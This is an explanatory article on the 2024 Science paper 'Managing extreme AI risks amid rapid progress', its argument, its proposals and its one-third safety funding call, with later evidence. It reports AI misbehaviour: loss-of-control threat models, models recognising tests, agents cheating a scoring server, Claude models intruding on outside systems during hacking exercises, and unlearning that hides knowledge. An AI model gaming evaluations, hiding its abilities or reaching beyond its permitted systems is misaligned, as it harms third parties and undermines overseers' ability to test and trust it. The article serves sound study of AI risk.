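# The 2024 Science paper "Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress" and its call to spend a third of AI R&amp;D on safety

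## The paper, its authors and its argument

*Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* is a four-page policy article on the dangers of advanced artificial intelligence (AI), by the computer scientists Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton and 23 co-authors. *Science* published it online on 20 May 2024 and in print four days later. The authors warn that AI could harm whole societies, with human extinction as the worst case, and that the world is preparing too slowly. They list unsolved technical problems and propose measures for governments. They also ask large technology companies and public funders to spend at least a third of their AI research and development (R&D) budgets on safety and ethical use.

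The article went through peer review but contains no experiment or survey. The publisher's press release, on the Scimex page *How do we manage the 'extreme risks' posed by advanced AIs?*, describes it as a Policy Forum, the journal's format for policy commentary. The authors build a case for action from other people's published findings.

By first-listed affiliation, seven of the 25 authors worked in the United States, six in Canada, five in the United Kingdom, four in China, two in Israel and one in Germany. Most are computer scientists. Bengio, Hinton and Andrew Yao of Tsinghua University hold the Turing Award, the highest prize in computing, and Stuart Russell of Berkeley co-wrote the standard AI textbook. The University of Oxford's press release, *World leaders still need to wake up to AI risks*, also lists the legal scholars and social scientists Gillian Hadfield, Lan Xue and Qiqi Gao,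 the historian Yuval Noah Harari, and Daniel Kahneman, the psychologist and Nobel laureate in economics, who died shortly before publication.

In an online comment under the paper's 2023 draft, *Managing AI Risks in an Era of Rapid Progress*, one co-author praised it for having "no participation from industry", though some co-authors had ties to industry. Shai Shalev-Shwartz was chief technology officer of Mobileye, which makes driver-assistance systems, Pieter Abbeel had co-founded a robotics company, and Hadfield had advised OpenAI on policy until 2023.

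### From the draft to Science

Each version came out just before an international summit on AI safety. The Center for Human-Compatible AI (2023), Russell's institute at Berkeley, dates the draft to 24 October 2023. That was the week before politicians and technology executives met at Bletchley Park in England, as VentureBeat noted at the time. The Science paper appeared on 20 May 2024, the day before the follow-up summit opened in Seoul. Philip Torr of Oxford, a co-author, used the occasion to ask governments to move "from vague proposals to concrete commitments".

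The draft had 24 authors, and the computer-vision researcher Trevor Darrell joined for the final version. The draft already contained the one-third proposal and most of the argument about risk. The research agenda grew from five areas of work in the October text to six in a revision, which added bias and the values of different populations, and then to nine in the Science paper. The final text also includes an estimate that only 1 to 3% of AI publications concern safety.

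The governance proposals became more specific between the October draft and the Science paper. The October draft asked governments to be ready to "pause development" of exceptionally capable systems. The revised draft, *Managing AI Risks in an Era of Rapid Progress* (Bengio, Hinton and colleagues, 2023), spoke of halting both development and deployment, and of restricting such systems' autonomy in important social roles. It also put the burden on companies to show that their plans kept risks acceptably low. In the Science paper this became a demand that developers provide safety cases, which are structured arguments, backed by evidence, that a system's risks are acceptable.

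### The argument, step by step

"Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress" begins its argument by describing how companies are competing to build generalist AI systems that match or exceed people in most cognitive work. It says companies also want these systems to be autonomous, meaning able to plan, use tools and pursue goals. By 2024, OpenAI and DeepMind had stated the ambition on their websites, and developers had connected GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023, to web browsers, chemistry equipment and other AI models. Large sums were going into capabilities research, which aims to make AI systems able to do more, and into compute, the computing power used to train, study and run models. Bengio and colleagues report that each year, investment in training the leading models was tripling, chips were becoming 1.4 times more cost-effective, and training algorithms were becoming 2.5 times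 more efficient.

They add that technology companies had the cash to make training runs 100 to 1,000 times larger. A footnote compares the $113.8 billion in cash and similar assets that Alphabet, Google's parent company, held at the end of 2022 with the full cost of GPT-4, which OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had put at more than $100 million. Spending 1,000 times that sum would have used up nearly all of Alphabet's reserve. The upper figure is best read as a limit on what a company could afford, not as evidence that anyone planned to spend that much.

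"Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress" is mainly concerned with frontier AI, the few most capable systems at a given time, which developers train on supercomputers costing billions. According to BetaKit's *Hinton, Bengio, among 24 expert signatories with policy-focused AI recommendations*, the policy supplement to the 2023 draft instead defined frontier AI as highly capable models that could pose severe risks to public safety. A regulation limited to the top few systems stops covering a dangerous model once newer ones overtake it, whereas a regulation based on danger still applies when the same ability has become cheap and common.

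*Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* asks readers to "take seriously the possibility" that generalist AI will outperform people across many critical domains within this decade or the next, but it gives no probability. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart et al., 2024), which surveyed 2,778 researchers in autumn 2023, gives some idea of what the field expected at the time. The combined answers gave a 10% chance by 2027, and a 50% chance by 2047, that unaided machines could do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. The 2047 date was 13 years earlier than in the previous year's survey. But when the question was about automating all occupations instead of all tasks, the 50% date was 2116. The gap of almost seventy years between the answers to two such similar questions is a reason not to rely heavily on either.

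Bengio and colleagues then turn to alignment, the degree to which an AI system pursues the goals its developers intend. They give two reasons why it can fail unintentionally. First, developers train a system with a reward signal, a score for its behaviour that rarely captures everything they want. Training strengthens whatever scores well, so where the score and the intention differ, the system follows the score. Second, training data never cover every situation, so a system can learn a goal that matches the intended one during training but not in new situations. In one experiment the paper cites, researchers trained a video-game agent to fetch a coin that always lay at the end of the level. When they moved the coin, the agent still ran to the end of the level.

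This step had the best evidence in 2024, since researchers had produced both failures in the laboratory and had seen language models flatter users instead of informing them. It was still a forecast that the problem would persist in far more capable systems, where a wrong goal could do serious damage.

The authors think people might then fail to correct the system or switch it off. A system that pursues almost any goal does better if it keeps running and has resources, so it has a reason to avoid interference. It might win people's trust, acquire money, influence decision-makers or copy itself to servers around the world. As precedent, the authors cite the computer worm, a program that spreads by itself and that defenders have struggled to contain since the 1980s. The worm shows that software can escape its makers, but not that software will plan to. The draft acknowledges this, describing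 failures that researchers had "so far seen only in theoretical models".

Later evidence gives some support to the paper's warning about loss of control, without settling the matter. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), which Bengio himself chairs, found in February 2026 that current systems lacked the abilities needed for a loss of control, but that it had become more common for models to distinguish tests from real use and to exploit loopholes in evaluations. Hendrix (2026) recounts in *Multiple Polls Find Most Americans Think AI is Moving Too Fast* that by October, AI agents run by OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had intruded on other organisations' computer systems. These breaches, which the companies disclosed themselves, fall short of the irreversible loss of control described in the paper, but autonomous intrusion into other people's systems was still a prediction in 2024.

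People could also lose control without any AI system resisting them. If AI systems work faster and cost less than people, a company or an army that insists on human checks may lose to one that drops them. Each might then hand over important decisions, even though all would prefer that nobody did. In 2024 this argument rested more on economic reasoning than on observation. It doesn't depend on what AI systems want, so it is easier to accept for readers who doubt the previous step. In *Pacing the Frontier*, a statement from July 2026, 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies wrote that every company and country faces "intense competitive pressure" not to slow down alone. Dawn Song, who co-wrote the Science paper, was among those who added comments. But the employees were writing about the speed of research, and their statement is not evidence that companies have given up human checks elsewhere.

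"Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress" concludes that society should prepare early, because being unprepared would do far more harm than preparing too soon. The draft draws a comparison with climate change, which society took decades to confront; for AI, "decades could be too long". This judgement depends on quantities that the authors do not estimate. Early preparation is worthwhile if the chance of disaster, multiplied by the loss that preparation would avert, exceeds the cost of preparing. If the disaster is extinction, even a small chance is enough, provided that preparation works. Someone who thinks the chance negligible, or who doubts that today's research will apply to future systems, can accept every earlier step of the argument and still reject this one.

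Besides loss of control, "Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress" lists the risks of social injustice, large-scale crime, automated warfare, mass manipulation and pervasive surveillance, none of which requires an AI system with goals of its own. It rejects a choice between addressing present and future harms, arguing that the two often have similar causes and remedies.

### What "consensus" means here

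Russell and the University of Oxford both described the Science paper as a consensus paper. The consensus is among the 25 people who signed it. According to the abstract, reproduced on RAND's page for *Managing Extreme AI Risks Amid Rapid Progress* (2024), there is "a lack of consensus" about how to manage extreme risks from AI. The two uses of the word are compatible, but a reader who sees only the press release could easily think the article represents the view of the whole profession.

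TIME described the draft more exactly when it came out, reporting that its recommendations were not new and matched the prevailing view among AI policy researchers already worried about extreme risks. Agreement within that group is informative, but the group by definition excludes researchers who weren't worried. The author list does extend somewhat beyond it. Abbeel had declined to sign earlier open letters on AI risk and told TIME that he preferred the draft's cautious optimism.

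Jan Brauner, a co-author of the Science paper, was also one of the senior authors of a survey of AI researchers by Grace and colleagues. Of the researchers questioned, 68.3% thought good outcomes from superhuman AI were more likely than bad ones. Between 37.8% and 51.4%, depending on the wording of the question, gave at least a 10% chance to outcomes as bad as human extinction. They disagreed about whether AI progress should go faster or slower, but about 70% wanted society to give safety research a higher priority. The Science paper's call for more safety research therefore had broad support in the field at the time, while its level of alarm was one position among several.

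Other surveys give quite different impressions, mostly because they ask different questions. Responsible AI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* reports that only 3% of researchers named existential risk as their greatest worry. That does not contradict Grace and colleagues, since a person can give extinction a one-in-ten chance and still worry most about disinformation. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) asked 272 experts to pick their top three concerns for 2025 to 2030, and the most popular choice, weapons and cyberattacks, drew just 26.8%. More recently, *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reported on a survey in which more than half of the AI researchers favoured slowing or stopping frontier development. That is stronger than anything the Science paper asks for now,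 though it does ask for governments to be able to halt development if dangerous capabilities appear.

Part of the disagreement may come from what people have read. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) reports that the experts least familiar with the basic ideas of AI safety were the least concerned about catastrophe. Perhaps learning the arguments makes people worry, but it is just as possible that worried people learn the arguments, and a single survey cannot distinguish between these explanations.

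### The measures for governments and companies

The authors want regulation to concentrate on frontier AI and to spare small, predictable models and academic research. Across the two versions and the press release, their programme comes to seven measures:

- Governments should set up expert institutions that can act fast, and fund them properly. In 2024 the US AI Safety Institute had $10 million a year, against $6.7 billion for the Food and Drug Administration.
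- Regulators need insight into AI development. They should require companies to register frontier systems and report incidents, protect whistleblowers, monitor the use of supercomputers, and test models for dangerous capabilities before release.
- Developers should have to present safety cases, as companies in aviation and other hazardous industries do, so that the burden of proof falls on them.
- Developers and owners of frontier systems should be legally liable for harms that they could reasonably have foreseen and prevented.
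- Strict requirements should take effect automatically when AI reaches set capability milestones, and relax if progress slows.
- For exceptionally capable systems, governments must be ready to license development, restrict autonomy, halt development and deployment, and demand security that can withstand state-backed hackers.
- Until the rules are complete, companies should publish if-then commitments, which are promises to take a named safety measure if a named capability appears. Outsiders should scrutinise them.

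The fifth measure deals with the uncertainty in the forecasts by having governments set requirements for each level of capability, so they need not predict how fast AI will advance. This works if someone can measure capability reliably, which is harder when models can detect that they are being tested.

The paper calls for these measures as well as much more research because its authors argue that knowledge alone would not change what companies do. A developer may know how to make a system safer and still skip the work, because it takes time and a rival might not bother. The draft compares such companies to manufacturers that release waste into rivers and leave everyone else to deal with the harm. Liability and safety cases would make neglecting safety expensive, and co-author Frank Hutter of the University of Freiburg expects the right regulation to shift industry's spending from more powerful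 systems to safer ones.

Regulation depends on research just as heavily. The draft states that if developers built advanced autonomous systems today, nobody would know how to make them safe or how to test their safety properly. If that was right, no company yet knew how to write the safety case that a regulator might demand for such a system.

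## The research the paper asks for, and where it stands

Bengio and colleagues name nine areas of research. Progress in five would make AI systems reliably safe: oversight and honesty, robustness, interpretability and transparency, inclusive development, and emerging challenges. The other four would help governments regulate in proportion to the risk, or limit the damage when safety fails: evaluating dangerous capabilities, evaluating alignment, risk assessment, and resilience. The authors think reliable safety needs breakthroughs, without which a careful developer must either release unsafe systems or fall behind less careful rivals. They don't promise that the research will succeed in time.

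Inclusive development means reducing bias and building in the values of the many populations that AI will affect. The emerging challenges are failures that researchers in 2024 knew only from theory or laboratory experiments, such as a system taking control of the channel that delivers its training reward. Evaluating alignment means finding out whether a system would use a dangerous ability, rather than whether it has one. Risk assessment also considers the society where the system is used, since the same hacking ability does more harm where hospitals run outdated software.

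Resilience means defending against people who misuse AI, for example by fixing software flaws before attackers find them. AI already helps a good deal with this. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that Mythos Preview found more than ten thousand serious vulnerabilities in important software within weeks, and that defenders now struggle to patch flaws as fast as AI finds them. Bengio and colleagues expect capable AI systems to eventually get around the defences people build. In their view, defenders will then need their own AI systems, and will first need to know how to make them safe.

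The authors say that "simply using more computing power to train bigger models" will not solve any of these problems. Much of the case for dedicated safety research depends on this claim, which can now be tested against results from 2026.

### Oversight and honesty

Developers train language models partly by having raters compare answers and rewarding the model according to their preferences. The reward therefore depends on whether an answer convinces the rater, which is a good guide to correctness only while the rater can recognise mistakes. Suppose a model writes a program that passes every check its reviewer runs but fails on a rare input. Training rewards that program as much as a correct one, and more than an honest admission that the task was too hard. This can happen without any intention to deceive, and it is more likely with a more capable model, which can make errors that its checkers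 can't spot.

Researchers can study the problem today by using a weak model in place of the human and a stronger one in place of the future system. Wen, Qiu and colleagues, in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, used a teacher with half a billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) and a student with four billion. The main task was to judge which of two chatbot answers people preferred. The teacher labelled the training examples, often wrongly, and the student learned from those labels. The experiment tested how close the student could come to the accuracy it would have reached with correct labels.

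The score is the share of the performance gap recovered:

(student's accuracy − teacher's accuracy) ÷ (accuracy with correct labels − teacher's accuracy)

If the teacher is right 60% of the time and correct labels would bring the student to 80%, a student that reaches 65% scores 0.25.

Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four published methods and recovered 23% of the gap. They then gave the problem to nine AI agents running Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6. Each agent had its own workspace and a vague starting direction. The agents chose their own hypotheses, ran their own experiments and shared findings on a forum. After five days, 800 hours of combined work and about $18,000, they had recovered 97%. One of their methods, which scored 0.93, searched the student's internal activity for a pattern that separated right answers from wrong ones, then gave more weight to training examples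 where that pattern matched the teacher's answer.

The comparison somewhat overstates the agents' performance. They could submit predictions to a scoring server unlimited times, so they were in effect tuning their methods on the test. Some also cheated. An agent could change its answer to a single question and see whether the score rose to learn the correct answer. In coding tasks, where the model had to judge whether a program was correct, agents ran the program. The researchers had predicted none of these tricks, and the agents found new ones after each fix. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) reports that the team detected and disqualified such entries.

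The legitimate methods generalized unevenly. The best one scored 0.94 on mathematics and 0.47 on coding, while the second-best scored 0.75 on mathematics and made coding performance worse. Wen and colleagues also tried a method on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production training system, but the gain was half a percentage point, too small to distinguish from noise. Anthropic describes this method in its summary as the agents' most effective, but the researchers report that it scored only 0.78 in the original experiment.

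A harder problem is that the scoring server held the correct answers, so its scores showed the agents which ideas worked. People supervising a system more capable than themselves would have no such answer key. The agents found good ways of learning from a weak teacher when the results could be graded. The original question of oversight is whether those methods would still work when nobody can grade the results, and this experiment could not test that.

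### Robustness

Robustness means behaving as intended in new situations and under deliberate attack. Bengio and colleagues cite a 2022 experiment in which Tony Wang, Adam Gleave and others, including Bengio's co-author Stuart Russell, trained a program solely to beat Go programs that play better than any human. The new program played Go poorly by ordinary standards, but it won by steering its opponents into unusual positions that they misjudged, a weakness their high average performance had hidden until researchers looked for it.

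Language models have similar weaknesses. Attackers look for wording that gets a model to do what its developer trained it to refuse, and the developer has to close every gap because attackers need only one. Models can also fail without an attacker, when a situation differs from what they were trained on or from what their instructions describe.

The clearest recent figures come from hacking exercises. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) describes how the UK government's AI Security Institute asked Claude Mythos 5 to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. The institute had left internet access on, as was its normal practice at the time. In nine of 43 runs, the model acted outside the exercise in ways that affected real people and organisations.

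Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) examines four other cases, in which Claude's instructions described a simulation with no internet access, but a faulty set-up had connected it to the open internet. Claude models gained unauthorised access to outside companies' systems. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other incidents as serious.

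One in five and four in hundreds of millions are poor estimates of the risk in ordinary use. In the exercises, the models were told to hack and ran without the safeguards on Anthropic's public models, while most of the transcripts in the search showed no sign of internet access. Human mistakes also let the models reach real systems. But people will keep making such mistakes, and a robust model would have stopped when the systems it reached turned out to be real.

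Bengio and colleagues cite evidence that some aspects of robustness improve as models get larger, while others stay the same or get worse.

### Interpretability

A language model consists of layers of simple units called neurons. Each neuron combines the numbers it receives into one new number, and researchers say that it fires when that number is far from zero. Interpreting a model means working out what makes its parts fire and how that affects the output. If this worked well enough, a developer could find a harmful tendency inside a model before the model acted on it. Bengio and colleagues wrote in 2024 that developers could test large models only by trial and error.

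For years the main obstacle was that single neurons seemed to respond to unrelated things. One well-known neuron in an image model responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. The leading explanation, known as superposition, was that a network with more concepts than neurons packs unrelated concepts into the same neuron. Many researchers therefore trained a second model, such as a sparse autoencoder, to untangle the first, and studied that approximation instead of the neurons themselves.

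Several groups challenged this view in 2026. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, by Arora, Wu and colleagues, found that neurons described a model's computation as compactly as sparse autoencoders did. In October, Cammarata's essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* went further and argued that researchers, Cammarata included, had misread the original evidence for superposition. Cammarata estimates that roughly 90% of neurons in the open model Qwen3-32B have one main job, counting positive and negative firing separately. Another 7% or so have two related jobs, and researchers do not yet understand the remaining 2 to 4%. In 2023, a project that Cammarata started at OpenAI had found only about 1.7% of neurons interpretable.

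Cammarata calls the argument a working hypothesis and the audits preliminary. The percentage depends on how much weak firing one counts and what one accepts as a single job. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) rely less on such judgements in a companion study, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*. In another open model, they switched off the weakest 92.2% of the neuron activations they were studying at each step, and the model's prediction error rose by only 2.9%. AI agents also wrote a short description of what each neuron does. Given only that description, another model was 95% accurate at telling whether a passage had made the neuron fire or was random text.

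In November, Anthropic's *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) examined what neurons add to a model's output as well as what activates them. One neuron in a Llama model fired for questions about the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and about who wrote the fourth Gospel. In both cases it pushed the model towards the word "John", though the questions seem unrelated. In the sampled cases, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less.

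Understanding each neuron is still some way from understanding the model, because so many work at the same time. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) tested 23 open models and counted how many neurons each must keep, for every word or part of a word, to limit the rise in error to 2.9%. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the share fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the number of neurons rose from about 14,000 to 286,000. No person can follow that many at once, but automated tools might, so the finding limits people's ability to read a large model themselves more than it limits interpretability in general.

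The new methods already have some practical use. In Shone and Dunlap's *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (2026), neurons helped an auditor find hidden behaviours in altered models, though classifiers trained on labelled examples were usually better at detecting harmful text. The study also tested methods of "unlearning", training meant to make a model forget hazardous knowledge. Most appeared to hide the knowledge instead of removing it, so an evaluator who looked only at the model's answers could easily have concluded that the knowledge was gone.

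### What a safety test can establish

A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether a model can do something hazardous, such as breaking into a computer system. Success shows that the model has the ability, but failure doesn't rule it out, because the testers may have written poor instructions or left out a useful tool, and further training could bring the ability out later. Bengio and colleagues conclude that any decision that relies on a model staying below a dangerous level of capability needs a large safety margin.

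To set an upper limit on what a model can do, testers need tasks that it fails, and these are harder to find for more capable models. Before Mythos 5 was released, METR (2026), an independent group that evaluates AI systems, tested it on 38 of the group's hardest software tasks. The model solved some that no public model METR had evaluated had solved, and the tests could not establish a limit. METR still judged that Mythos 5 probably could not fully and reliably automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks, basing this partly on past trends and information from Anthropic.

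Anthropic had the same problem. The blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) notes that the company's best task-based tests of automated research had saturated, meaning that models scored too near the top for the results to be very informative. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed the threshold meant to give early warning. This complicates the Science paper's proposal that rules take effect automatically at set capability levels, because even reviewers with extensive access to private data could say only that the models had plausibly reached one.

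Another weakness of alignment tests is that a model may behave differently when it recognises one. For example, if a model would misbehave in 10% of real tasks of some kind, but recognises nine out of ten tests and behaves well in those, testers would see misbehaviour in only 1% of their tests. Running more tests of the same sort would make that estimate more precise, but no closer to 10%.

The International AI Safety Report found that models increasingly recognise tests. In August, Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) listed as a limitation of its own assessment that this awareness might be more widespread than the company believed. Developers can look for signs of it in the reasoning a model writes out before it answers, but this works only while that reasoning reflects what the model is doing. Interpretability could provide a check that depends less on the model's behaviour, which is one reason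 the nine research areas are hard to pursue separately.

The *Risk Report* also shows what a safety case for a frontier model might look like. It argues from several claims, including that the models are unlikely to have strong hidden capabilities and that severe, pervasive misalignment is very unlikely to have gone unnoticed. It rates the risk from misalignment in high-stakes settings as low, up from very low in the previous report.

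METR reviewed this argument in October. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, describe their review as relatively lightweight. They worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, so they could check the reasoning but not the evidence behind it. Anthropic could have vetoed publication, but it made no redactions and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions. They expect different terms for future reviews. The claim that strong hidden capabilities are unlikely gets harder to defend as models grow more capable, so Anthropic will probably need better evidence to keep the same rating, and outside access to that evidence is likely to matter more.

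### Can more computing power solve these problems?

Taken literally, the premise of Bengio and colleagues is that training a bigger model does not by itself make it safe. The evidence from 2026 mostly supports this. More capable models have outgrown the tests meant to limit them, and the hacking incidents involved some of the most capable models of their time. Interpretability is a partial exception, since Cammarata found image models legible across a 300-fold range of sizes.

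But this premise needs qualifying, because developers can also spend computing power on AI agents that do safety research. In a follow-up to the April experiment, Anthropic had Claude devise training methods for ten alignment failures, including deception and flattery, and test them on public benchmarks. The methods closed 26% to 96% of the gap to a perfect result. The best ones still worked on tests Claude had not seen and on models up to 4.7 times larger. On deception, Claude's methods closed 85% of the gap on average, against 20% for proposals from six experienced researchers. The comparison was far from equal, because the researchers had at most eight hours and could not revise their proposals after seeing results.

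A separate trial came closer to real development. Claude Sonnet 5 worked on an early version of the stronger Claude Opus 4.8, before most of its alignment training. In 60 hours, Sonnet 5 closed 65% of the gap, compared with 72% for the released Opus 4.8. This result is better evidence that automated safety research can help with a frontier model than the failed production trial in April. It also supports the literal premise, because the early version was already the size of a frontier model and still needed this work.

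All of these results depend on a trusted score. Anthropic acknowledges that its benchmarks are only proxies for real-world misalignment, and that it did not test whether the improvements would persist through extensive further training. A monitoring model found attempts to cheat in 39 of about 1,600 transcripts. The company is cautiously optimistic that it caught most of them, because the model being monitored still tends to reveal them in its written reasoning, but it warns that future models might not.

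Automation has achieved less where progress is hard to verify. METR (2026) wrote in its June progress report that agents could complete software projects that would take experts days or weeks, if progress was easy to check. In *When AI builds itself*, Anthropic says that people are still better at choosing which problems matter and which results to trust. That advantage may not last. The company examined 129 moments where a human researcher had taken a wrong turn. By April 2026, its best model proposed a better next step in 64% of them, up from 51% for the best model the previous November. However, another Claude model judged the proposals, and the sample included only moments where the human had left room for improvement.

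Automation speeds up capabilities research too, and may help it more. Success is easy to measure when the goal is to make a training program run faster. On a standard task of this kind, Mythos Preview achieved a 52-fold speed-up, while a skilled person would need four to eight hours to reach fourfold. Anthropic says that alignment research more often involves "fuzzier" problems. If so, a company that divided its computing power equally between capabilities and safety could still advance capabilities faster.

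Wen and colleagues therefore expect the bottleneck in safety research to shift from coming up with ideas to designing good measures of success. They think a general method for learning from a weak teacher could get around this bottleneck by training AI agents to judge work that people cannot easily grade. But the method would have to work without known correct answers to check against, and someone would have to verify that it did before trusting the agents' judgements.

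## The one-third proposal: what it asks and how far off it is

The one-third proposal is a single sentence after the list of research areas. Bengio and colleagues call on "major tech companies and public funders" to spend "at least one-third of their AI R&D budget" on those areas and on "ensuring AI safety and ethical use". They describe this share as "comparable to their funding for AI capabilities".

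The one-third proposal is an appeal, and none of the paper's measures for governments would enforce it. Governments' role in the proposal is to fund research, and they could also offer prizes or advance market commitments, which are promises to buy a product if someone develops it.

The proposal's wording is open to interpretation. It does not define how large a company must be to count as "major". An "AI R&D budget" might include the final training run of a commercial model or only the experiments that precede it. "Safety and ethical use" is broad, so work on bias or on defending hospitals against hackers counts as much as work on alignment.

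"Comparable" is also hard to reconcile with the one-third figure. If safety gets a third of the budget and capabilities research gets the rest, capabilities research gets twice as much. The two amounts match only if the remaining third goes to something else, such as applying existing models to medicine. That is plausible for a public science agency, but less so for a company whose main business is building better models.

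The authors do not explain how they arrived at one-third. Alongside the proposal, they cite a 2021 research agenda by Dan Hendrycks and colleagues, which sets out open problems in machine-learning safety. Elsewhere they mention nuclear energy as an industry where government oversight reduces risk, but they don't say how much it spends on safety. That figure would be a poor guide for AI anyway, because reactor operators largely apply safety engineering that already exists, while much of the money for AI safety would go on finding out what works.

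Suppose a company has an R&D budget of 100 units and spends 6 on safety and 94 on capabilities. It can reach a third in two ways:

| | Safety | Capabilities | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 6 | 94 | 100 |
| Move existing money | 33.3 | 66.7 | 100 |
| Add new money | 47 | 94 | 141 |

A company that spends 6% of its AI R&D budget on safety could reach one third by moving money from capabilities research, which would multiply its safety budget by 5.6 and cut capabilities research by 29%. If it left capabilities spending unchanged, safety spending would have to grow to half that amount, or 7.8 times its starting level, and the total budget would rise by 41%.

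AI budgets have been growing so fast that a 41% increase may be less prohibitive than it sounds. Anthropic's spending on compute doubled about every six months from mid-2025 to mid-2026, according to figures that the economist Li Gan cites (Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*). A budget growing at that rate gains 41% in three months. A company with such a budget could reach a third by giving safety all of one quarter's growth, without cutting anything. To stay at a third, it would have to give safety a third of each later increase.

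### What the measured shares show

Bengio and colleagues estimate that 1 to 3% of AI publications are about safety. The Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO), a data project at Georgetown University, puts the share at about 2% in *Still a drop in the bucket*, based on some 45,000 safety articles published between 2018 and 2023. The number of safety articles published each year more than quadrupled over that period, but the rest of AI research was growing too.

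The 2% figure uses a broad definition of safety research. ETO counts research that helps AI systems work in real conditions with few harmful side effects, which includes robustness, explainability, bias and cooperation between people and machines. Someone concerned only with loss of control would count far fewer articles. The definition is narrower than the Science paper's in one respect, because it excludes AI tools for detecting network intruders, which Bengio and colleagues would class as resilience. ETO's staff labelled a sample of articles, and a classifier sorted the rest. The data cover only public work with English titles and abstracts, so they miss companies' unpublished research.

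The share is higher at the field's leading conferences, ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS, where safety papers rose from 0.3% of accepted papers in 2019 to 8.3% in 2026, not yet counting this year's NeurIPS. These figures come from a language model that classified 55,794 papers by title and abstract. It put fairness, truthfulness and explainability in separate categories, so its definition of safety was narrower than ETO's and can't explain the higher share. Some of the difference must come from growth since 2023, and some may exist because safety work makes up a larger share of papers at leading conferences than in the literature as a whole.

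The conference papers are also spread unevenly across the nine research areas. Of the 2,328 safety papers, 657 were about interpretability and 55 about dangerous-capability evaluations. Only nine were about control, the study of how to contain a model that may be working against its developers. A company or funder could spend a third of its AI R&D budget on safety and still neglect several areas.

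A company's publications are a poor guide to how it divides its research effort. *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?* (2026) used a language model to sort 59 OpenAI posts, 86 Anthropic posts and 233 Google DeepMind papers by title. It found that the safety share had been rising at OpenAI and falling at Anthropic. But a company that starts writing more about its coding tools lowers its safety share even if no researchers change roles, and the author acknowledges that this may explain Anthropic's decline.

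Anthropic has since published an estimate that safety work used about 6% of its AI R&D compute between 13 and 20 July 2026, as EconoTimes reports in *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July*. One week is a short sample, because starting or finishing a large training run could shift the share considerably. The estimate is also the company's own, though Anthropic plans to let outside evaluators monitor such figures. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes that frontier companies report three things, including compute allocation.

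Even the highest of these shares, 8.3% of conference papers, would have to quadruple to reach a third. But the proposal is about spending, which none of these figures measures.

### Why papers, staff, compute and money give different answers

Anthropic warns against reading its 6% as a measure of total effort. Safety research usually needs less compute than training frontier models, as the Chinese technology site IT之家 reports in *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026). A researcher who studies why a model deceives its users may need only a small model and a few chips.

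A company might give safety 20% of its research staff and 6% of its R&D compute. If compute accounts for three-quarters of R&D spending and staff for the rest, safety gets a quarter of 20% plus three-quarters of 6%, or 9.5% of the money. The company could truthfully report any of these three percentages. Counting papers would give a fourth, since one paper may cost a thousand times as much as another.

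The effect of the money also depends on how it is split between staff and compute, because research needs both ideas and the compute to test them. *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* (Tadepalli, 2026) models software progress as proportional to labour^0.55 × compute^0.45. Nobody has shown that safety research follows this formula. If it did, a company that raised its safety compute 5.6-fold but kept the same staff would speed up safety research only about 2.2-fold. For a 5.6-fold speedup, it would also have to expand its staff, human or AI, 5.6-fold.

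### Work that is both safety and capabilities

All these percentages also depend on where safety research ends and capabilities research begins. Training on raters' preferences, for example, makes a model less likely to mislead or insult people. It also makes the model better at following instructions, which is a large part of what customers pay for.

Suppose a company spends 6% of its AI R&D budget on work that serves only safety, 20% on work that serves both safety and capabilities, and 74% on work that serves only capabilities. Its safety share is 6% if the mixed work counts as capabilities and 26% if it counts as safety. A company under pressure to reach a third could get most of the way there by relabelling the mixed work as safety, without changing any of its research.

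Richard Ren, Dan Hendrycks and colleagues documented a version of this problem in the 2024 paper *Safetywashing*. They found that scores on many safety benchmarks rose along with general capabilities, so a developer could present ordinary capability gains as progress on safety.

The most recent work on this boundary comes from people who want to limit capabilities research. Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define "capabilities activities" for the purpose of pacing?*, look for a definition that would still hold if companies reframed their work to escape it. They think the boundary is too fuzzy to classify everything correctly, and would rather count some harmless work as capabilities than miss work that speeds up AI. Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, likewise count all compute with any positive effect on capabilities as capabilities compute, even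 if the work also improves safety.

The same rule would make a one-third quota much harder to evade. The company in the example would be back at 6% and could raise its share only through work with no capability benefit. But it would then have less reason to do research that makes models both safer and more useful, which is the research it can most easily justify to its investors. A looser rule avoids this problem but permits relabelling. Bengio and colleagues do not say which they would prefer.

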